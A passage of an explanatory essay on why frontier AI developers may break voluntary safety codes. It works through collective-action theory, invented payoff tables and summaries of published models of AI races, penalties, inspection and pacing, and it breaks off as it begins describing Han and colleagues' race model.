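# Voluntary codes and enforced rules for AI developers competing in a race

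## Why developers may break rules they would all prefer

A voluntary code is a set of rules that a developer of advanced artificial intelligence chooses to adopt and can leave without legal penalty. Under external enforcement, someone other than the developer, such as a regulator, court, insurer or treaty partner, applies rewards or penalties. Some proposals start as voluntary codes and later become enforced rules. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wants developers to submit their models for safety testing voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

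The difference matters most for frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, because they compete so closely. Their leaders often want the same outcome. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), one of several mathematical models of AI races, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But a developer can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still gain by speeding up, whatever its rivals decide.

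### Common interests and separate choices

Social scientists call this a collective-action problem: each party gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on a shared interest, even if they all agree on the goal, unless someone coerces them or offers those who help a separate incentive. Firms in a competitive industry would all like a higher price, which requires them to produce less, but each firm gains by selling more, so the price falls and they all earn less. Olson also argued that strong commitment does not solve the problem, since citizens feel strong loyalty to their countries and benefit from law and order, yet no major modern state has managed to live on voluntary contributions.

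The result depends on the kind of benefit at stake. Olson defined a collective good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from other members of the group once any member has it. A safer course of AI development fits the definition fairly well. If one developer's caution lowers the chance of a disaster, its rivals are safer too, including those that took no care at all. Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* illustrates it with air pollution, where one person's cut in emissions is too small for anyone to notice, so that person may leave the effort to others. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, noted that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The label is a little unfair, since Olson made an exception for small groups, and frontier developers are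 a small group.

The best-known illustration comes from ice hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with a 1969 *Newsweek* report, published after the Boston player Teddy Green suffered a grave head injury from a stick. Players still went without helmets, some because they thought a helmet would slow them down and others because they feared ridicule. One called it foolish not to wear a helmet but did not wear one "because the other guys don't", adding that if the league imposed a rule, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Another Boston player, Don Awrey, vowed after seeing Green's injury to wear a helmet whatever anybody thought, but Schelling remarked that Boston's television viewers knew he was not wearing one. A few press quotations are thin evidence of what players generally wanted, though the Taipei Times (2005) adds that they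 almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret ballots.

### Five developers and a prize

In an example with invented numbers, five identical developers each decide whether to hold back from a risky step. A developer that holds back loses 4 in sales or time, but reduces the common danger by an amount worth 1.5 to each of the five, including itself. If all five hold back, each gains 7.5 and loses 4, ending with 3.5. If none does, each ends with 0, so all five would prefer that everyone hold back. But a developer that takes the risky step avoids the loss of 4 and gives up only the 1.5 that its own restraint was worth to it. It ends up 2.5 better off, however many of the others hold back.

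Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma: each party does best by breaking ranks whatever the others do, but all end up worse off if everyone breaks ranks than if no one does. Schelling extended the idea from two players to many and singled out the size of the smallest group whose members gain by holding back even if nobody else does. Here that size is three. If three developers hold back, they get 0.5 each, compared with 0 if nobody does, and the two outside the group get 4.5 each. A code with partial membership can therefore benefit its members, but any of them would do better still by leaving. This means the code is not self-enforcing, since a self-enforcing agreement is one that no member would gain by leaving or breaking, even with no outside authority to punish them.

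The industry already faces something close to this simple version. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described the filters that Anthropic runs to detect and block output that could help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, the filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. Some other companies run such filters and some do not, and at the time nothing required any company to keep them. A company that removes its filters saves money, but the added danger falls on everyone. Amodei feared a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove the filters to cut costs, and doubted that any single company could solve it by acting voluntarily.

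That kind of failure can happen without a race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, also treats competitive pressure and failures of cooperation as separate problems. A race is competition in which being first or ahead brings a large extra reward, so that a rival's restraint makes speeding up more profitable. The example becomes a race if we add a prize of 10, split equally among the developers that do not hold back, since they go fastest. If all five hold back, nobody is ahead and each receives 2.

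| Rivals holding back | Holds back, no prize | Breaks ranks, no prize | Holds back, prize of 10 | Breaks ranks, prize of 10 | Gain from breaking ranks, prize of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 16 | 10.5 |

All five developers still prefer general restraint, which gives each of them 5.5, to a race among all five, which gives each of them 2. But the gain from breaking the rules, which was previously 2.5 however many rivals held back, now rises as more of them do, because a developer racing alone takes the whole prize. Schelling found the same pattern in whaling, where a ship outside a rationing scheme catches more whales the more the other ships cut back. He contrasted this with a lighthouse whose users share the bill, where each new subscriber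 makes it cheaper for the next to join.

The prize also raises the smallest group that gains from restraint from three developers to all five. If four hold back while a fifth races, the four now get 2 each, the same as if all five raced. Olson came to a similar view of firms that limit their output to keep up a price. He argued that such a group usually needs every firm to take part, since one firm outside can expand until it has taken all the benefit. Every firm then has a reason to hold out for a larger share in return for joining, which makes agreement harder still. Olson allowed for an exception where the outsider's costs rise steeply as it grows. By the same reasoning, a laggard that cannot get enough computing power to exploit its rivals' pause is less of a threat to a code than one that can.

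How well this applies to real AI developers depends on how much of the prize goes to the fastest. The steep rise in the table comes from assuming that a developer that holds back gets none of the prize unless all the others hold back too. If a company can release a model six months late and keep most of its customers, the temptation is closer to the flat 2.5.

### Penalties and who pays them

Without the prize, a penalty slightly above 2.5 for racing makes restraint the best choice for every developer. With the prize, the penalty has to exceed 10.5. A penalty of 8 would be enough as long as three rivals or fewer were holding back. If four were, the fifth developer could race, pay the penalty and still end up with 8, while the careful developers got 2 each. A developer gains only 4.5 by racing when nobody is complying, so an enforcer that bases its fine on that gain will set it much too low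 to deter racing when nearly everybody is complying.

It also matters who faces the penalty. Suppose that a code fines its signatories 11 for any breach and leaves everyone else alone. No signatory will break it. But a developer that is deciding whether to sign, and expects the other four to comply, would get 5.5 by signing and 16 by staying out. Staying out therefore gains it 10.5, the same amount it would gain by signing and cheating if there were no fine. Each of the five can make the same calculation, so the code may end up with no members. If the fine were trivial, all five might sign the code and then ignore it. The economist Scott Barrett based a theory of which treaties states will join on this conflict between strict terms and wide membership.

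This problem can be solved in two ways. One is a common rule that binds every competitor at once, whether or not it has signed anything, which is what the hockey player was asking for. The other is a voluntary code that takes effect only if all five developers sign. A developer that refuses then expects a free-for-all worth 2 instead of a solitary lead worth 16, so signing becomes the better choice. Schelling listed arrangements like this, which make everybody's choice conditional on everybody else's, alongside coercion and enforceable contracts. Someone must still collect the fine from a signatory that cheats, and any one developer can block the whole code by refusing to sign.

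An enforced rule can also be a bad rule. Suppose each of five developers had to give up 4 to show restraint, and each act of restraint were worth only 0.5 to every developer. Perfect enforcement would then give each developer 2.5 in return for 4, leaving them all 1.5 worse off. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, raised a similar worry in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), a reply to Amodei's essay. He pointed to bills in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour in some cases, that they are using one. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and they may train people to ignore warnings that matter. Frazier also warned that high compliance costs favour established companies. Amodei himself conceded that overly prescriptive laws can waste time on tests that improve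 nothing. The case for a penalty therefore depends on evidence that the particular rule is worth enforcing, as well as evidence that companies would break it.

### Hidden breaches

A penalty deters breaches only to the extent that they are likely to be detected. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine in the race has to exceed 21 to have the same effect. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 105, which may be more than a developer could pay. A code can therefore fail even if its fines are heavy and every developer has signed it, and the remedy is inspection. Schelling observed that it usually matters for enforcement whether an outsider can monitor each party's choice or only the total. For example, a sudden jump in the industry's capabilities would show that some developer had raced, but not which one.

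AI training is hard to observe. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, compared a pause in AI development with arms control and judged that violations would be much harder to detect in AI. Training runs are easier to conceal than missile silos, and their inputs have many ordinary uses. The essay called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". As the bottom row of the table shows, the reward for cheating is greatest when everyone else complies, which is also when inspection is most needed.

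### Distrust among willing parties

Some codes fail even though nobody wants to cheat. In an assurance problem, each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the others will. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, because hunters can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. The example becomes an assurance problem if the prize is removed and restraint works only when it is complete. The danger then falls by an amount worth 7.5 to each developer if all five hold back, and does not fall at all if even one carries on. A developer that expects the others to hold back gets 3.5 by joining them and 0 by carrying on, so it has no temptation to cheat. But if it suspects that one rival will carry on, it expects to lose 4 by holding back, with no reduction in danger. It is stable for all five to hold back and also for all five to carry on, and which happens depends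 on what they expect of one another.

Schelling's main distinction is between prisoner's dilemmas and assurance problems. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint requires coercion, an enforceable contract or something equivalent. In an assurance problem, the parties will restrain themselves once each is confident the others will, and communication alone may be enough to bring this about. If a bad habit has already set in, they need some way to switch together, as drivers do when a country changes which side of the road it drives on. Inspection helps in both situations, by giving an enforcer the evidence to punish unwilling parties in a prisoner's dilemma and by giving willing parties the confidence to go first in an assurance problem.

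The two can be hard to tell apart, as the helmets show. A player may go bareheaded because he thinks a helmet slows him down, in which case he gains by doing so whatever the others do, or only because he fears ridicule, in which case he will happily wear one as soon as the rest do. Schelling noted that a rule also changes how the choice looks, since wearing a helmet voluntarily may seem cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

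Opinions differ on whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms rivalry between states in both ways. At a meeting in October 2026, some participants described the decision to let AI systems design their own successors as a prisoner's dilemma, and others objected. In response, the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer modelled the decision as a game between two parties in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Which game it is depends on whether the risks add up. If each launch brings a separate danger, a developer's own launch adds the same amount of danger whatever its rival has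 done, so a private gain large enough to justify launching in one case justifies it in the other. If both launches carry one shared danger, the second adds nothing to it. A developer whose rival has launched then has no reason to hold back, but one whose rival is waiting would create the entire danger by launching, and may well prefer to wait too.

A race can turn an assurance problem back into a dilemma. With the prize of 10 added to the version where only complete restraint works, each developer gets 5.5 if all show restraint, but a developer that breaks ranks alone gets 10. Any prize above about 4.4 creates this dilemma. So the claim that developers merely distrust each other depends partly on how much the winner would take.

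Company leaders tend to say that they are willing to pause but distrust their rivals. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause, and he answered "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such statements are weak evidence of what a company would do, because a developer that means to cheat gains even more from a rival's pause than an honest one does, and so has at least as much reason to sound willing. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reported that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, suspected the company wanted people to discuss a pause it did not plan to take, with its expected stock-market listing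 in mind. Willingness to pay for inspection or accept a binding penalty would be a better test, because both would hurt a cheat more than an honest company.

Even a company that cares only about safety may not stop alone. Anthropic argued that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up, and that a pause by one laboratory would change who is in front and accomplish little else. If that is right, stopping alone can do more harm than good. But the argument is convenient for any company that wants to keep going, and it relies on the company's own judgement that its rivals are less careful.

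### Restraint without an enforcer

Voluntary restraint can still hold when the parties meet repeatedly. Taylor's *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation* credits David Hume with seeing this. Thomas Hobbes in effect treated the prisoner's dilemma as a single encounter, whereas Hume allowed for the future and for how heavily people discount it. Suppose that the five developers, with no prize at stake, face the same choice every year, and that one breach ends everyone's restraint for good. A developer that breaches the code gets 6 instead of 3.5 in the first year and 0 in every year after. Complying is the better choice if the developer values each year at no less than about 42 per cent of the year before. If the prize is offered every year, the figure rises to 75 per cent, so the code needs members who are much more patient. Patience would not help if the winner of one round gained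 such a large lead that its rivals could no longer punish it.

How soon rivals detect a breach also matters. If they discover it only after a second year, the developer that cheated collects its gain twice, and the thresholds rise to about 65 per cent without the prize and 87 per cent with it.

Small numbers help with both. Olson quoted Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbours, Hume said, would each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. In a small group, the others notice when one member lapses and may respond. Olson thought the outcome in small groups was impossible to predict in general, a more hopeful view than he took of large ones. One member may even care enough to act alone. If a developer's own restraint were worth 5 to it instead of 1.5, it would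 give up 4 for it whatever the others did, and they would benefit without doing the same. But Olson's small groups do best when their members are not competing for the same customers. Frontier developers are few and can watch one another's products closely, and they are also rivals of the kind that, in his analysis, normally need every firm to take part.

The remaining support for restraint is a private reward for good conduct, the separate incentive that Olson thought large groups needed. Business customers may prefer a supplier with a good safety record, and engineers may prefer to work for one. In the five-developer example, a reputation worth more than 2.5 to each company that holds back would sustain restraint without an enforcer. In the race, it would have to be worth more than 10.5, and customers would have to be able to distinguish a developer that held back from one that only said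 it had.

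## What mathematical models say about restraint without an enforcer

In the invented example, the five developers could only hold back or not, and their losses from a disaster were fixed in advance. Economists and AI researchers have built models in which developers choose how careful or how fast to be, and a disaster wipes out their own winnings along with everyone else's. The models below have no regulator and no fines, unlike the evolutionary models that add sanctions to a race. In some of them developers race until disaster strikes, while in others self-interest alone can slow them down.

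### A race with one decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

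A team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level multiplied by the enmity. The cut also raises the team's risk of causing a disaster, but only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(enmity × n), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Below complete safety, doubling the number of teams halves their safety, and halving their enmity doubles it. If μ is close to 0, so that skill hardly matters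 and cutting corners decides the race, teams take almost no precautions.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case where μ is 2. It gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
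| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities, a result that surprised the authors. The most capable team then wins, but its lead limits how cautious it can be. The runner-up could overtake by setting its safety level below the leader's by slightly more than the capability gap between them. It will decide against this only if the leader's safety level is no higher than that gap divided by the enmity. A close race is therefore more dangerous when capabilities are public, because the teams know it is close.

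More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

These results depend on the assumption that every team decides once, at the same time as the others. No team can catch a rival cutting corners and respond, so threats, reassurance and inspection have no effect, and learning that a rival is close behind can only make a team more tempted to cut corners itself.

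Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, used a different model and reached a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of those resources go to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm that had dropped out just as hard, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

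Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. If the number of firms is below the critical number, it also makes the outcome safer, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. Above that number, it makes the outcome more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few competitors.

### Two firms that can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, rather than just once. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a month at full speed adds one unit. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises by itself at a steady rate g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises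 half as fast as the capability of a firm at full speed.

The danger depends on how far the more capable of the two firms is ahead of safety. Economists measure it with a hazard rate, the chance of a disaster per month given that none has happened yet. If D is the firm's distance ahead of safety, the hazard is 0 when D is zero or negative, and λ₀ + φ(D) when D is positive. The constant λ₀ allows the hazard to jump as soon as a firm gets ahead of safety. The function φ starts at zero, never falls, and never gets steeper as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. During a pause, the danger remains until safety catches up with existing models.

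Before any disaster, firm i earns profits at the rate exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Its profits grow at the rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at the rate β as its rival's capability rises. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so if both firms advance at full speed, both firms' profits grow at the rate α − β.

Would the two firms rather race or keep pace with safety? Suppose they start level with each other and with safety, that the hazard is a constant λ whenever they are ahead of it, and that they discount future profits at a rate r. If both advance exactly as fast as safety, there is no danger and profits grow at g(α − β). Each firm's future is then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current monthly profit. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the firms may not survive to collect them, and the future is worth 1/(r + λ −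 (α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if r − g(α − β) is no larger than r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger pacing avoids, and the right side is the growth it gives up. With g at 0.5 and α − β at 0.04 a month, the firms prefer pacing once the hazard reaches 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2 per cent a month. If r is 5 per cent a month, pacing is worth about 33 months of current profit. Racing is worth 50 months at a hazard of 1 per cent and 25 months at 3 per cent. When the hazard grows with the distance above safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race from the safety line the same value to the firms.

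Two per cent a month is a high threshold, equivalent to a 21 per cent chance of losing the whole business over a year. Below it, both firms would rather race, so they have no collective-action problem with each other, and a voluntary code would fail because neither wants it. However, the calculation counts only the firms' own profits, so the case for an enforced rule would have to rest on the harm to everybody else.

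The firms in the model are also very impatient. Their discount rate, r, must exceed α − β, since otherwise the profits from racing could add up to infinity. In this example, they must value a profit a year away at less than about 62 per cent of the same profit today.

### Racing, pacing and the range between

A shared preference for pacing does not guarantee that pacing will last. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies to find out when it does. Under the racing strategy, a firm always advances at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind its rival races. A firm that is ahead may advance to its preferred distance above safety, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are level with each other race when they are below safety, match safety's speed when they are level with it, pause when slightly above it, and race when far above it.

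Which strategies are stable depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If g is 0.5, α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the cutoffs are 2 and 5 per cent a month.

| Effective hazard per month | Both firms prefer joint pacing | Racing is stable | Pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | No | Yes | No |
| 2% to 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Yes | No | Yes |

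The lower cutoff concerns whether one firm would leave a pacing arrangement, but it has the same formula as the condition for the firms to jointly prefer pacing. This is because a firm that races alone sets the frontier by itself. It faces the same danger as if both raced and earns at least as much. Each firm can therefore get at least the value of a joint race by racing, whatever its rival does, and will leave a pacing arrangement that is worth less than that.

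The upper cutoff applies to a firm that expects its rival to race regardless. The rival's progress reduces the firm's profits whether or not the firm slows down, and if it does slow down, it also gives up growth of (1 − g)α. The firm therefore slows down alone only if the hazard is higher than the growth it gives up.

Between the cutoffs the firms have an assurance problem, and one firm slowing down first may not solve it. In one example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make slowing down alone a mistake. Fiercer rivalry widens the range between the cutoffs. If α and β both rise by 0.05, the lower cutoff stays at 2 per cent and the upper one rises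 to 7.5 per cent. Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs.

Even a very high hazard does not always make the leader slow down. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up means losing growth for a long time while the danger continues, so the leader prefers to keep racing. A company that thinks alignment research is many years behind its models could therefore accept the whole argument for pacing and still refuse to pause.

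### Hidden progress and mistrust

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability as it changes. Real companies keep new models private for a time, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag L. A firm that cheats can then race unnoticed for L months and build a lead of L(1 − g), which its rival can never close if both race afterwards. Pacing still fails below the lower cutoff and can survive any lag above the upper one. Between the two, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the figures used above, including a discount rate of 5 per cent a month, the longest tolerable lag is about 12 months at a hazard of 3 per cent and barely two months at 2.2 per cent.

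Firms may therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches the opposite conclusion about information because it models a race with one decision, in which news of a rival's strength is a reason to cut corners. When firms keep making decisions, each needs such news to know when to retaliate.

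A firm's ability to see its rival stop matters just as much. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which stopping is permanent and the danger comes from developing the technology rather than having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and won't want to continue alone. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger keeps growing. Both may then race until disaster strikes, which becomes certain in this model.

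Every equilibrium also ends in disaster if the firms trust each other too little, meaning that each thinks it likely enough that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. At middling levels of trust, both an immediate stop and a race to disaster are possible, and better monitoring can do harm. A firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's stop is tempted to let the rival stop first, which can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Monitoring has to become faster still before it helps.

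### Three labs and a takeoff period

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a numerical model of a race among three labs. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capabilities research, devotes 5 per cent to safety and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that does more capabilities research reaches the end of the period sooner but has less time to learn about safety.

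A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its business and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier raises a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
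|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule here is the single research share that is best for the three labs together, not for the public. Even so, it nearly halts their capabilities research.

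To explain the gap, Gan asks how much another month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard, added up over the whole period, to be worth accepting. Under a common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. For a racing lab, it must be at least 8.3 points, 33 times as much. The lab's own delay removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all three labs would, which triples the requirement to 0.75 points. The other 7.5 points are needed because a lab that waits alone loses some of its chance at the prize.

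The contest's share of the extra danger depends on which of the two causes is removed first. If speed stops affecting the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. But if each lab first has to count all the danger its own research adds, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and then ending the contest closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores most of the danger it creates will take larger risks for the same prize.

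The model also estimates what one careful lab can achieve. In each row below, one lab limits its research and the other two respond in their own interest.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three follow the limit | Part of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

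When one lab limits its research, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the limit achieves less than a third of what it would if it bound all three labs. The three would not all keep a voluntary promise to hold research at 0.06 per cent, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, they found that if one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to one lab's small step toward caution depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's business, and speed up if it is worth less.

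### Open research and the White House accord

Gan finds that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, without anyone imposing it, if they all published their findings on capabilities immediately. This would remove both causes of the race. No lab could get ahead, and because each lab's research would move all three forward together, each would weigh the full effect of its work on how soon the danger arrives for the whole industry.

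In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan acknowledges these limits and treats the result as a benchmark. The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so it also leaves out deliberate harm by people who use the published findings.

The White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits, does not slow the race in this model because it sets no limit on speed. The audits could still reduce the danger by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The labs would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, which would undo part of the benefit. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1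 per cent.

Those racing labs would have no computing power left for customers, which no real company could sustain for long. This happens in the model because Gan leaves income from customers out of what the labs try to maximise. The accord figures are therefore better evidence that labs would offset some of the added safety than of how much they would offset.

### A scenario rather than a forecast

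Gan states that the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. Gan assumed that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest's large role therefore partly reflects the speed Gan assumed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 per cent.

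The model cannot be calibrated if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes the labs settle on a 50 per cent share. With a takeoff that short, each month at a dangerous level of capability carries so much risk that getting past that level quickly has its own safety benefit. If Gan keeps the original strength of the contest, the labs race even harder.

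The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because the labs would then go faster than the assumed speed even without competition. Gan notes that in surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates were not specifically for a full-speed takeoff, for which the figure should be higher, but the risk in the model's central case is still much higher than the typical researcher's estimate.

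The model's least secure conclusion is that slowing down helps. This depends on safety researchers learning at a steady rate while capabilities are held back. If they learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and Gan finds that neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would then slow down.

### When danger restrains the racers

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, enough danger makes racing unstable, but Gan's labs race even at a 75 per cent chance of ruin. Over 18 months, that chance averages about 7.7 per cent a month, above the upper cutoff of 5 per cent in the first paper's worked example. The comparison is rough, since most of the hazard in Gan's scenario comes near the end. However, Gan's labs choose one research share and keep to it, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Gan also assumes that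 the danger ends with the takeoff period, which gives the labs an end point to hurry towards, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms remain in danger for as long as they are ahead of safety.

Greater danger may have no effect on the decision to race. Kapelko's *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) summarises a model with this result from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The first developer to launch pays the cost of launching and takes most of the value, and the follower gets the rest. If the AI proves unsafe, both suffer the same loss, so the loss cancels out when a developer compares leading with following.

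Suppose that launching costs 1, the follower gets 20 per cent of the value, the AI is safe with probability 0.8 and a disaster costs each developer 10. Under the formulas, developers race once the AI is worth about 2.1, but launching first makes a loss on average until it is worth about 4.7. Tan calls the range between the two values the "Suicide Region". If a disaster costs 100 instead of 10, the race still starts at about 2.1, but launching first makes a loss on average until the AI is worth about 33.

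The models' conclusions about restraint depend on whether a developer makes itself safer by holding back. In Tan's model it does not, because its only alternative to leading is to follow a rival into the same danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that pauses stops the frontier from moving until its rival catches up, and the rival may then pause as well. Which model is more realistic depends largely on how far ahead the leader is. A company with a long lead controls the frontier and can gain time by waiting, while one with several rivals a few weeks behind can gain very little.

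Self-interest can therefore sustain a slower pace if a disaster would harm the firms enough, if they can quickly see what their rivals are doing and if they have not already gone far beyond what safety research can handle. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that firms know exactly how great the danger is, but real firms have to act on what they believe. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over 18 months is about 0.6 per cent a month, and the firms in the worked example begin to prefer pacing only at 2 per cent a month. If such firms believed the risk was 0.6 per cent a month, they would race even if they trusted each other completely.

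## Pledges backed by penalties: models and experiments

The firms in those models can punish a rival only by speeding up. Other models let a developer penalise its rival directly, or sign a pledge and face a penalty for breaking it. The Anh Han of Teesside University has built several of these models with colleagues, and has since helped to run the same race as an experiment with human players and with language models. Nearly all the evidence below therefore comes from one research group and its collaborators.

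### A race in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers that choose between safe and unsafe work in each round of a race. Safe work costs c and moves a developer forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The two developers share each round's income, b, in proportion to their speeds. The last column uses b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

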